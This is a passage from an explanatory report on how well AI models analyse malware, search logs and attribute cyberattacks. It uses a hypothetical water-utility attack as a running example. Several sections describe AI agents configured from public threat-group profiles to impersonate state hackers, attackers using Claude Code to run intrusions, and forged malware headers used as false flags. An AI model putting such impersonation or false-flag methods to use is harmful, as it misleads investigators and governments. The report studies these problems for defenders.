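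The table combines the Windows and Linux results. A harmless file rated suspicious or malicious counts as a false alarm. Missed malware includes malicious files that got no usable answer from a model.

| Model | Direct: accuracy | Direct: missed malware (of 598) | Direct: false alarms (of 597) | Itemised: accuracy | Itemised: missed malware | Itemised: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
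| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.2% | 41 | 1 | 88.0% | 74 | 69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.8% | 47 | 3 | 84.4% | 135 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1% | 17 | 65 | 72.0% | 292 | 43 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.0% | 112 | 7 | 84.3% | 103 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.9% | 125 | 7 | 85.2% | 118 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.9% | 135 | 32 | 70.7% | 212 | 136 |

Direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models. Where both methods gave a usable answer, the gap ranged from 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Badly chosen cut-offs explain only part of this gap, since direct verdicts stayed ahead even when Choi used the correct answers to pick the best cut-off for each model. This is likely because a sum scores each claim separately, whereas a direct verdict can reflect how the clues fit together. But the result depends on the model and the formula. With an older model, Gemma3-27B, direct verdicts raised so many false alarms that the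 itemised method scored 16.3 points higher.

Itemised claims make a verdict easier to inspect. A reviewer can see which claims produced the score, change the weights and recompute the verdict without rerunning the model. Choi reproduced all 9,456 stored verdicts this way, including those of two models that their provider had withdrawn. But no expert checked whether the claims were true, so the reproduced verdicts could still rest on false claims. The verdict also depends heavily on the formula. Choi found that the test formula and the one that the MARS software normally uses gave the same label in only half of the cases.

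A correct verdict doesn't show that a model understood the program either. Choi trained a simple statistical classifier on five features: processor type, file size, the randomness of the bytes, and whether the file was packed or signed. Averaging the shares of malware and harmless files classified correctly, it scored 93.6% on Windows files and 88.8% on Linux files, while the models' direct verdicts averaged 92.4% and 90.9%. The classifier had an advantage because it trained on files from the same collection, where 88% of the programs for 32-bit Windows were malicious but only 14% of those for 64-bit Windows were. On the 300 files hardest for the classifier, its accuracy fell to 71%, while the models got 84% to 94% right. The models must therefore have used other clues, though these could include product and publisher names as well as signs of behaviour.

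In practice, malicious files are much rarer than in this test, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are malicious. At the rates in the table, GLM-5.2 would catch 92 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so 65% of its alarms would be right. GPT-OSS-20B would catch 77 and raise about 530 false alarms, so 13% of its alarms would be right.

The verdicts also varied when Choi tested the same files ten times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same direct label every time for only 5 of 15 malicious Windows files. Many of these changes were between "suspicious" and "malicious", which matters little if both lead to a closer look, but matters more if a product acts automatically on a "malicious" rating. Attackers can also craft files to mislead AI analysers.

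### Working out what code could do

Defenders need to know what a malicious file does as well as whether it is malicious. Xuan and colleagues tested whether models can match functions in decompiled malware to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. In one example, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a function that removes the hooks security software uses to monitor other programs. The model correctly classified the function as impairing defences, but it also listed four techniques that the function does not use. One was deleting the traces of an attack, which resembles the function's real behaviour only in that both involve removing something.

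The model repeated this mistake when asked about that technique alone, with the official definition in the prompt. It said that the function's name, "unhookModuleExports", strongly suggested what the function was for. The original name was gone, however, and a language model had supplied this one in an earlier step. The name happened to fit, but a wrong name could also be used as evidence in the next step, and an analyst who sees only the final report would not know where it came from.

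Across 181 functions and 14 techniques, a plain prompt had 72% precision and 68% recall. Xuan and colleagues' system, TTPDetect, raised these to 93% and 94%. It lets the model fetch related functions and gives it a checklist for each technique, including signs that point to a different one. Without the related functions, recall fell to 74%, because a single function often doesn't show what the code is for. For instance, a function that copies browser cookies into a file looks less like preparation for theft if the model isn't given the code that sends the file out. Without the checklists, precision fell to 78%.

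When TTPDetect searched for code that sends stolen data to an attacker, its similarity search ranked a function that floods a server with traffic among the best matches, because both send data over a network. The language model then rejected that match. With the plain prompt, only a third of the functions that the model labelled as sending out stolen data did so, and the model found only a sixth of the functions that did. The full system made no false matches for this technique but missed a third of the real ones.

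On eight real malware files, TTPDetect reported 95 techniques, and manual checks confirmed 83 of them. The other 12, about one in eight, were wrong, and each could mislead an investigator who took it as proof of what the malware could do. Precision also depended on the underlying model. It was 76% with GPT-4o and 90% with GPT-4.1, and these models are now old.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles to find where this kind of analysis fails. In each puzzle, an agent must work out how a program functions to recover a hidden text. This takes skills similar to those used in malware analysis, although the puzzles are not malware. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, solving 62% of the puzzles overall, with 93% on an easier set and 48% on a harder one. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.4, for example, solved fewer puzzles than GPT-5.

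On the harder set, successful and failed runs did about equally well at mapping a program's structure. But 76% of successful runs recognised the central calculation, compared with 46% of failed ones. Only 19% of failed runs worked out the conditions that a correct answer had to meet, yet 54% wrote a program to produce the answer. At least a third of failed runs therefore built a solution without working out those conditions. A language model judged whether a run had understood each point, and it was slightly stricter than a human expert, so the true share of such runs may be somewhat lower.

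More time and money helped little. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle let Opus 4.7 solve 14% of the puzzles it had failed, and other changes to the limits recovered at most 15%. In a puzzle, the agent learns that it has failed when the checker rejects its answer. Malware has no hidden text to recover, and so no such check, which means an agent with the same gap in its understanding could finish its report and present a guess as a finding.

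Models may also do better on programs that resemble published examples. Opus 4.7 gave the exact answer to 7% of the easier puzzles using only their descriptions, not the programs themselves. On the harder set, GPT-5 failed 30% of the puzzles it had solved before when they were renamed. The models could still solve most of the puzzles after such changes, so they were not simply remembering answers.

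### Reading a sandbox report

Running a program avoids some of these problems because it produces a record of the program's behaviour. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests whether models can interpret such records. The researchers ran malicious files, including ransomware, password stealers and programs that disable security software, in CrowdStrike's sandbox. They wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about the resulting reports, with help from a language model and checks by experts. The models answered only 15% to 28% of the questions correctly.

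These figures are low partly because the scoring was strict. A question could have up to ten correct options, and an answer counted only if the model chose all of them and no others. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only 20% of the time. A model with a low score may therefore still be right about most individual claims, but the models of 2025 could not reliably give a complete and accurate account of a program's behaviour. Models that reason at length before they answer had improved greatly at mathematics and coding, but they gained little here.

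More evidence does not always produce a better verdict. Choi ran 20 programs for 60 seconds each on a machine with a simulated internet connection, then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the recordings along with decompiled code. When the model gave itemised verdicts, adding the recordings raised the number of malicious Windows programs it caught from five of seven to all seven, but lowered the number of malicious Linux programs from six of seven to five. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to assume a sandbox run corrects a model's reading of the code.

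### Searching logs for the attacker

After investigators establish what a program is capable of, they use logs to find out what the attackers did. The two recent benchmarks most relevant to this work seem to contradict each other, because models raised too many alarms in one and missed almost everything in the other.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 scenarios recorded on Windows and Linux machines. Some scenarios contained attacks and others only ordinary activity. The models had four tasks. In triage, a model decided whether a piece of a log showed an attack. In the other three, it looked for persistence (a way for the attacker to get back in later), lateral movement (a jump from one machine to another) or exfiltration (the removal of data). The table combines results from the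 benchmark's two sets of scenarios, with logs in a compact format. Each cell gives the number of attacks found, followed by the number of false alarms.

| Model | Triage (10 attacks) | Persistence (9) | Lateral movement (24) | Exfiltration (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10; 15 | 5; 3 | 2; 3 | 7; 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7; 12 | 7; 8 | 5; 12 | 5; 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10; 134 | 8; 42 | 11; 45 | 7; 37 |
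| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10; 133 | 7; 25 | 12; 41 | 7; 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10; 24 | 4; 18 | 5; 19 | 3; 5 |

In triage, four of the five models caught every attack, but the two Gemini models also flagged about 80% of the 166 harmless pieces. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four models shared, and in 18 of them the models relied heavily on suspicious names of files, programs or tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a harmless scheduled task "the most damning evidence" because it was named "clear_logs". The model was confidently wrong about what had happened, based only on what the name suggested the task could do.

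Lateral movement was much harder to detect. The best model found half of the cases, while GPT-5, which raised the fewest false alarms on this task, found only 2 of 24. That combination would be dangerous at the water utility, where investigators need to know whether the attackers moved from the office network to the machines that control the pumps.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave models a more open task. An agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no alert and no hint about where to look. It had to write its own database queries and flag the exact time of every malicious event. Across 26 simulated attack campaigns, the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events, and no run by any model found them all.

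This score also makes performance look worse than it would in an investigation, because a single action by an attacker can leave many log records and an investigator may need only a few of them to understand what happened. Chona and colleagues also calculated results by tactic. Opus 4.6 found at least half of the events for 5 of the 13 tactics, which is consistent with an average of 3.8% if most of the malicious records belong to the other tactics. The other four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach half for any tactic. None of the five met the benchmark's minimum for working without supervision, which was to find half of the events for every tactic.

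The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from how much searching the models had to do. Anand and colleagues usually gave the models a short stretch of logs around the attack, often only 20 seconds long, so the models only had to interpret them. Chona and colleagues hid the attack among tens of thousands of records, and an agent that wrote the wrong query never saw the evidence. A model that too readily flags records as malicious can therefore still miss an attack if its queries don't retrieve the relevant records.

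### When "nothing found" is wrong

A false all-clear is a wrong finding that no attack took place, or that the attackers did nothing beyond what investigators already know. It is harder to catch than a false alarm because it usually ends the search and gives analysts no specific file or log entry to check. In the alert tests by Tsegai and colleagues, most agent designs treated empty search results as a sign of safety. The same mistake can occur in a full investigation if the relevant log was never switched on, if it has expired, or if the attackers deleted it.

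How much an all-clear should reassure anyone depends on how often the tool finds the thing it is looking for. Suppose that investigators at the utility think there is a 30% chance that the attackers reached the pump controls. They ask a model to search the logs for lateral movement, and it reports none. If the model finds half of all such movement and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the attackers got through falls to

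(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

If the model finds 2 cases in 24, as GPT-5 did, the chance falls only to 28%. The answer "no lateral movement found" is worded the same at either detection rate, but at this lower rate it is almost worthless. A manager who takes it to mean "the attackers did not reach the pumps" would be far too confident.

Some systems distinguish missing evidence from evidence of absence. Choi's software records whether each observation succeeded, failed, timed out or was unavailable, and it instructs its models not to conclude from missing evidence that a program lacks some behaviour. If such a system reports nothing malicious, readers can at least see what it did not examine.

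### Whole investigations

A real investigation combines these tasks, and an early mistake can spoil later steps. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents from training platforms for security analysts, using 229 questions about network traffic, memory, malicious files and logs. The models ran as agents that could use forensic tools and install new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident correctly but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in 5.

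Older models scored lower in the same test. GPT-4o averaged 58% and completed three incidents, and o3-mini averaged 41% and completed one. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger and would probably complete more. But progress has been uneven across tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than Sonnet 4.5, still did poorly in the open log search.

Jajodia and colleagues also recorded whether a model that failed a question had given up, run out of turns or given a wrong answer. They call the wrong answers "confident but incorrect", but they did not measure stated confidence, so "confident" here means that the model gave an answer. Sonnet 4.5 gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions and GPT-5 to 15%, compared with 58% for o3-mini.

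The newer models rarely gave up, though. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1%. Wrong answers made up 42% of GPT-4o's failures but 77% of GPT-5's. An analyst using GPT-5 would see fewer errors overall, but would less often be warned of a failure by the model giving up. The pattern does not hold for every model family, since wrong answers fell from 76% of failures with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63% with Sonnet 4.5.

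Many failures followed from earlier ones. For example, an agent that could not extract a malicious document from network traffic could not answer questions about the document. Errors therefore tend to cluster in the same incidents. With about nine questions per incident and an independent 82% chance of getting each one right, a model would be expected to complete about 4 of the 25 incidents, but Sonnet 4.5 completed 8. Clustering makes an incident that starts well more likely to be completed, but it also means that several findings in a report may agree only because they share one mistake.

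### Where models match or outpace people

Models do very well on some narrower tasks. Jajodia and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 135 alerts, each with the network traffic around it, and asked whether the alert was real. It correctly classified 98% of the alerts from one collection and 97% of those from another, while the small model GPT-4o-mini managed only 75% and 51%. GPT-5 recognised all 80 false alarms but missed 3 of the 55 real attacks. At that rate, an organisation with 20,000 alerts a day, 20 of them real, would miss about one attack a day. That may still be an improvement if nobody would otherwise look at most of the alerts.

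The models also have advantages in speed and cost. In Choi's test, the typical direct verdict took between 2 and 29 seconds, depending on the model, at an estimated cost of $3 to $6 per thousand files. The tool's fixed rules alone caught half of the Windows malware and none of the Linux malware, and even the least accurate model did far better.

The way people set up the work can improve results further. When Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 one question at a time instead of all at once, its score on malware analysis rose from 61% to 76%. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) likewise reports better results when models follow a fixed sequence of steps than when they reason freely.

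Human experts miss things too. Two of the malware files that Xuan and colleagues studied had detailed reports by human analysts, which listed seven techniques. TTPDetect found six of these. It also reported 24 others, of which the researchers confirmed 21 by hand and rejected three. The analysts may have left some techniques out on purpose, because a report does not have to be exhaustive, but a reader who took the reports as complete would have missed most of what the programs could do.

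The answer keys for these tests also contain human errors and judgment calls. Anand and colleagues found that the times in the official record of a simulated attack often differed from the logs by several seconds. Of the 19 false alarms they examined closely, four involved activity that could be hard to judge without knowing the organisation, such as a command that switched off integrity checks. Some apparent model errors may therefore be reasonable suspicions.

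None of this evidence gives an error rate for human analysts that can be compared with the models' rates. Choi, Anand and colleagues, and Jajodia and colleagues did not have analysts work through the same files, logs and incidents under the same time limits. A security team would have to test a model and its own staff on the same cases to find out whether the model makes more mistakes.

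## Naming the attacker

Files and logs can show how someone erased the water utility's data, but they rarely show who did it. Investigators infer the attacker's identity from several kinds of evidence, and intelligence agencies keep some of the strongest evidence secret. The utility's AI assistant can use only the utility's records and what others have published.

### What attribution rests on

In 2018, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. The guide directs analysts to five kinds of evidence: tradecraft (an attacker's habits, roughly its TTPs), infrastructure, malware, intent, and outside sources such as reports by security companies. It ranks tradecraft highest, but a habit becomes weaker evidence once it becomes public, because other attackers can then copy it.

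Shared code is strong evidence when few people had access to it. Rid and Buchanan cite Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program. They shared key modules whose code was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both programs. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) recounts another case, in which code from a program that attackers used against the US Department of Defense in 2008 turned up later in malware of the Turla group. But many attackers use free or commercial tools, and a match on one of those is weak evidence of who they are.

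Attackers also reuse servers and domains to save time and money. A rented server may lead investigators to registration records at the hosting company, while a hijacked one leads first to an innocent owner. The utility's assistant can compare addresses with published lists, but it can't demand a hosting company's records.

Working hours can narrow down where attackers are. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, they described infrastructure whose activity dropped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched business hours in Shanghai. The security company CrowdStrike placed another group in Russia because the group had built most of its programs during the Russian working day. This clue would be nearly useless at the utility because states A and B are neighbours and probably keep similar hours.

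The choice of target can point to a motive. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals. One spying program contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests a government. But motive can mislead in a crisis. If states A and B are in a crisis, B has an obvious reason to sabotage A's water supply, but so does anyone who wants the two states to fight. In the 1998 Solar Sunrise case, US officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were teenagers. Rid and Buchanan warn of a similar mistake with an invented example, in which Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume without good evidence that Iran directed them.

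None of this easily links a threat group to an organisation, but sometimes a careless person supplies the connection. In 2014, a CrowdStrike researcher followed the online name "cpyy" through domain registrations to a man called Chen Ping, and then to his photo album. Details in the pictures matched a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the Chinese military. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing, but note that two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online identities.

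Meng and colleagues describe how analysts then join these pieces into graphs that link attackers, servers and TTPs across incidents, so that a hypothesis about one attack can extend to others. An error in one link can spread through the graph in the same way.

### What public evidence leaves out

In intelligence work, "aperture" means the range of sources an investigation can draw on. According to Rid and Buchanan, a wide aperture matters most for finding out who gave the orders, which an intercepted phone call may reveal. For this reason, they expect states with capable intelligence agencies to be better at attribution than even the best companies.

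Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at the US Department of Defense, NASA and other institutions that came to light in 1998. Investigators started with digital traces. Military intelligence staff then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Investigators needed these other sources to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

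Outsiders often see a much weaker case than insiders do. Nextgov's *You Don’t Need to Catch Hackers in the Act* (2016) quotes an investigator who had worked for two of the companies that examined the 2016 break-ins at US Democratic Party organisations. Having seen some of the private evidence, he was confident that Russian groups were responsible, but he thought the case would be much harder to make from the public evidence and that outsiders' doubts were valid. Companies also differ in how they describe attackers. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019) explains that a research team's description depends on what the team can see, its position and its incentives.

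A model that reads only public material has the same gaps. Suppose an agency in state A is 99% certain that state B is responsible for the attack on the utility because it intercepted the order, while the public evidence supports only 50% confidence. A well-calibrated assistant should answer 50%. If it answers 90%, it is overconfident even if B is responsible, because the evidence it has read doesn't justify that figure.

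### A test on 100 anonymised reports

In *AthenaBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can name an attacker from a description of its behaviour. They collected 100 public threat reports and had GPT-5 rewrite each one as a list of facts, replacing the group's name with "they" and dropping every sentence that mentioned another group. People then checked the lists for clues that gave the answer away, such as a reference to Russian military intelligence. Twelve models had to name the group described in each list.

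GPT-5 did best, with 39% correct. GPT-4o scored 35%, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 31%, and the models with downloadable weights scored between 15% and 26%. When GPT-5 could search the web, its score rose to 63%.

Much of the task is probably recall, although Alam and colleagues describe it as inferring the most likely culprit from fragments of behaviour. One list names three malware families and gives the exact web domains that the attackers used, and a model that can recall which group owns any of those families can answer "APT41" without weighing the evidence. The gain from searching supports this reading, since it was 24 points for naming groups but less than 4 for identifying attack techniques, where looking up a name would help less. On the night of the attack, a search by the utility's staff would find no published report on the incident.

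In some ways the lists are easier than a real case. The facts came from finished investigations, so the models did not have to find them in logs. The lists also omit the names of other groups, and background mentions of such names caused most of the errors in Qian's tests.

The results cover models only up to GPT-5, and newer ones may do better, but progress at naming groups had been slow. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, accuracy at identifying attack techniques rose from 36% to 76%, while accuracy at naming groups rose by eight points. The test used only 100 reports, so the eight-point gain could be chance. GPT-5 scored 30% on the half of the reports that Alam and colleagues released to the public, which implies 48% on the other half. Better reasoning should help a model weigh the evidence in a list, but it can't supply evidence that the list leaves out.

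An answer counts as correct if it matches the name that a company or researcher published, so the test measures agreement with earlier attributions. If a company blamed the wrong group, a model gets the point only if it repeats the mistake.

Every report in the test also had a known attacker, and the instructions did not offer "unknown" as an answer. Real attackers may be new, or may belong to a group that nobody has named. If this were true of one incident in four, a system that always gives a name would be wrong about all of those, and GPT-5's accuracy would fall from 39% to about 29%. In every case, the reader would see a short explanation followed by a definite name.

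### A system built for attribution

Developers have tried to improve on these results by giving models a library of past cases. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that splits the work among several agents. One model extracts TTPs, indicators, malware names and dates from the material an analyst supplies. The system then searches 2,199 threat reports for the passages most similar to the query. Another agent judges whether those passages are relevant and, if they are not, starts a web search. A final agent names the most likely group and the country behind it, and writes a justification.

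With web search turned off, Rani and Shukla tested the system on 30 reports that they had kept out of the collection. The table shows the results with the two best models in the final step.

| Final model | Correct group: first choice | Correct group: first two | Correct country: first choice | Correct country: first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

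These figures are generous because the system answered each case three times, and Rani and Shukla counted the case as correct if any answer was right. GPT-4o's 63% is 19 cases out of 30. If only one of the three attempts was right in each of those 19 cases, a single attempt would be right 21% of the time. An analyst who asks once would therefore get an accuracy somewhere between 21% and 63%. The sample is also small enough for luck to matter a great deal.

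Countries were easier to name than groups, partly because there are fewer of them. More than 150 groups were possible answers, and a handful of countries account for most of the well-known groups. This helps a government that cares more about which state was involved than which group. But the test checked only whether the system named the country that public reports associate with a group. It did not address whether that country's government ordered the attack.

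Rani and Shukla had GPT-4o rate the system's justifications from 1 to 10, and the averages were 8.9 for fluency, 8.7 for coherence and 8.6 for informativeness. None of the ratings measured whether the reasons were true or supported the answer. In one case, the system attributed the work of the Russian group APT28 to another Russian group, APT29. The justification was that APT29 targets governments and defence, uses stolen accounts and is active in Europe and North America. It listed much the same traits for APT28, which the system ranked second, so it gave no grounds for preferring APT29.

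Rani and Shukla treat this case as a sign of robustness because the right group was among the first two. That is fair if an analyst reads both names as open possibilities, but less reassuring if a summary for a minister includes only the first. The system gave no confidence figure with its answers, and Rani and Shukla leave confidence scoring to future work.

Older statistical methods often report higher accuracy. Hussain and Petrova (2026), in *Threat Actor Attribution Applying a Tactics–Techniques–Procedures Approach*, reached 93% with a classifier that used TTPs together with the victim's location and industry, and they found that the added context improved the results significantly. These figures depend heavily on the number of suspects. Among the earlier studies that Hussain and Petrova review, one reached 89% with 12 possible groups, while another, with 1,027 threat actor entries in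 its data, ranked the right one in its top five only 54% of the time. Using the victim's location and industry also assumes that attackers keep to their usual targets. A classifier that has learned that X attacks utilities in state A will lean towards X the next time one is attacked, which is reasonable unless another attacker chose that target so that X would be blamed.

### Counting the same evidence again

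Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of an attribution. Suppose that, before examining the erasing software, investigators at the utility assign a probability of 0.3 to group X being responsible, 0.3 to a rival group Y, and 0.4 to all other attackers combined. These starting probabilities are called priors.

They then find a tool that X often uses. If X carried out the attack, the chance of finding this tool is 0.8. It is 0.4 if the attacker was Y or anyone else, because the tool has other users. The new probability for X is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of the same product for every suspect:

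P(X | tool) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

X is now the leading suspect, but it is still more likely that someone else did it.

Next, the assistant finds two more reports that blame X. One is a news story about a security company's blog post on the tool, and the other is a threat report that cites the same post. Neither contains a new observation. If the assistant treats them as second and third pieces of evidence, it multiplies by the same likelihoods two more times. The table shows the effect, along with a case in which other attackers imitate X and are therefore more likely to use the tool.

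| Times the tool counts as evidence | Probability of X if others' likelihood is 0.4 | Probability of X if others' likelihood is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 46% | 36% |
| 2 | 63% | 43% |
| 3 | 77% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 58% |
| 5 | 93% | 64% |

In the middle column, each repetition doubles the odds on X. Five reports that all go back to one blog post would raise the probability of X above the assistant's 90%, although the evidence supports only 46%.

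An analyst can avoid this by asking how likely each new report would be if the earlier one were wrong. A news outlet would have covered the blog post whether or not X was guilty, so its story should not change the probability that X was. A second company's analysis of different files from the utility would add evidence, but less than the first company's did if both compared the tool with the same collection of old malware.

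Language models do not usually carry out this calculation step by step, so the table does not describe how they reach a figure. But the way they receive evidence makes the mistake more likely. A search for the passages most similar to a query tends to return passages that resemble each other, including copies of one original claim. Rani and Shukla's system also cuts reports into overlapping pieces, so the model can receive the same sentence twice from one document. A model would have to trace each claim to its origin to detect the repetition.

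An assistant can double-count evidence even without a second report. If the investigators raised the prior for X because of the border crisis, they have already accounted for B's motive. An assistant that then lists "B has a strong motive" among the evidence against X counts that motive again.

Imitation, unlike repetition, weakens even a single observation as evidence. If the probability of seeing the tool when someone else is the attacker rises to 0.6, one observation raises the probability that X is responsible from 30% to only 36%. If everyone could imitate X perfectly, it would stay at 30%. An investigator who doesn't know how many people can copy a tool therefore doesn't know how strongly a match implicates X.

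### Planted traces at the 2018 Winter Olympics

A false flag is a more deliberate kind of imitation. On February 9, 2018, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer knocked out the official website, Wi-Fi and other systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within weeks, researchers had found features in the malware that pointed to North Korea, China and Russia. Cisco's Talos researchers found similarities to tools of the North Korean group Lazarus and to malware from earlier attacks on Ukraine, and Intezer found code shared with several Chinese groups.

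The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus. Microsoft's software for building programs leaves a hidden record in each file of the tools that produced it, called the Rich header. In one sample of Olympic Destroyer, this header exactly matched the one in a data-wiping program that Lazarus had used before. In March 2018, the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the header by copying it from the older program. The header indicated build software from 1998, but the sample referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist then.

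The forgery suggested that another attacker wanted to frame Lazarus, which had no obvious reason to forge its own header. By then, US intelligence officials had told *The Washington Post* that Russian military spies were responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. In October 2020, the US Department of Justice charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service over this and other attacks.

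Some researchers noticed a false clue without making a confident error. It was true that the header matched a Lazarus program, and given what anyone knew in February, it was also right to call Lazarus a suspect. It was false that Lazarus did it, and because anyone can edit a header, the match did not justify certainty even before Kaspersky exposed the forgery. Talos avoided the error by publishing the resemblances and declining to name a culprit.

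A language model in the same position could confirm the match against a database, get the same result in every run and report high confidence without testing whether the header was genuine. Kaspersky exposed the forgery by comparing one part of the file with another. An agent with the right tools could make the same comparison, but only if it treated an exact match as something to check.

Attackers may plant a false flag to make the public doubt the attribution, and so weaken the political will to respond. They may not expect to fool intelligence services, which, as The Cipher Brief points out, have sources beyond the technical traces. An assistant that tells journalists or legislators that the attack "looks like Lazarus" would help such an attacker, even if the agencies know who was responsible.

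### AI agents in the role of known groups

Forging evidence used to take skill and time. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents make it easy. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the public ATT&CK profiles of five groups: APT28, APT29 and Sandworm from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. In 20 experiments, the agents then attacked two simulated networks that other AI agents were defending.

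On the simulated company network, the attacking agents succeeded in all ten experiments. Balassone and colleagues listed the techniques these agents used and calculated precision, the share that appeared in the profile of the group being imitated. Precision was 80% for APT29, 71% for APT28, 64% for APT41, 60% for Sandworm and 55% for Lazarus. On the better-segmented military network, the defence succeeded in nearly every case, and the attacking agents used few techniques from their groups' profiles.

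Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now operate like state-backed groups, which fundamentally undermines attribution from tactics, techniques and procedures. The agents needed little more than a group's public profile as instructions. A preliminary test with different software and a different network gave similar precision for two of the five groups. Governments base sanctions and indictments on attribution, so easy impersonation would matter.

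Balassone and colleagues measured precision by comparing each agent's techniques with the profile it had received, so the figures do not measure whether anyone would mistake an agent for the real group. Testing that would also require comparing the agents with the other groups' profiles and with an agent that had no profile. Many techniques are common to most attackers, so an agent that imitated nobody might also score well. No analysts examined the attacks and tried to name the culprit.

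The agents also behaved so similarly that they could hardly have passed for five different groups. All of them began with the same techniques. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, they took over the defenders' management software, a habit that appears in none of the profiles. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces bore little resemblance to the assigned groups and were "too generic", which conflicts with their claim that defenders could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. A shared habit might help investigators recognise an AI agent, although it would not help them identify who was running it. All the attackers used the same model and software framework, so other models may behave differently.

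Part of the problem is older than AI agents. American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution* observes that operations look alike in their early stages, until the attackers activate the part that does the damage. In TechTarget's *Why it's difficult to attribute nation-state attacks*, the security researcher Jon DiMaggio explains that criminals already study what analysts publish about state-backed attackers and copy those attackers' techniques.

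The agents left out much of what investigators would look for in practice. They used no custom malware, phishing emails or encrypted links to their own servers, and they did not destroy forensic evidence. Investigators could still use rare code, rented servers, individuals' mistakes and intercepted orders as evidence. Future agents may copy some of these features, especially if instructed to, but they could not get another group's private code or payment records from a public profile.

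The experiment is therefore good reason to give TTPs less weight, roughly as in the move from 46% to 36% in the example, but it does not show that TTP-based attribution no longer works. The assistant at the utility is easier to mislead than an intelligence agency because most of the assistant's evidence comes from public profiles and technical traces. An attacker can configure an agent from X's public profile so that the attack resembles the profile the assistant compares it with.

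### An attribution that outsiders could not check

AI agents also create a new source of evidence, because the company that runs a model can see what its users ask for. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that attackers used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, and estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work.

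Several security researchers objected that the company had published too little to support this. Kevin Beaumont, for instance, pointed out that it had published no indicators. Without them, other companies could not look for the same attackers in their own records or compare them with groups they already tracked. The account also did not give the evidence connecting the users to the Chinese state.

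This criticism leaves open whether the attribution was right. Anthropic could examine the accounts and the attackers' instructions, which no victim and few governments would have seen. Publishing everything might have helped the attackers avoid detection next time. But without the full evidence, readers had to trust the company's judgment as well as its data when it claimed "high confidence". *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, from the security company Sophos, generally reserves that rating for judgments based on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's case met such a standard.

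Eichensehr (2020) argues that governments that publicly blame a state for a cyberattack should release enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. The same reasoning applies equally to a company that accuses a state. Other investigators' agreement adds information if they can compare the evidence with their own, but not if they can only repeat the conclusion.

Anthropic's announcement received wide news coverage, and a model that searches for GTG-1002 may find dozens of articles that name China. Those without evidence of their own all rely on one company's assessment, so the model should count them as a single source.

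## Anchoring and automation bias in human analysts

A person usually reads a model's answer before anyone acts on it. At the water utility, a security analyst sees the model's wrong answer, "group X, linked to state B, 90% confident", and has to decide what to tell the government. The analyst may catch the mistake, but if they accept it, the government will hear it from a human expert, which may make it more convincing.

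### Four ways to misjudge advice

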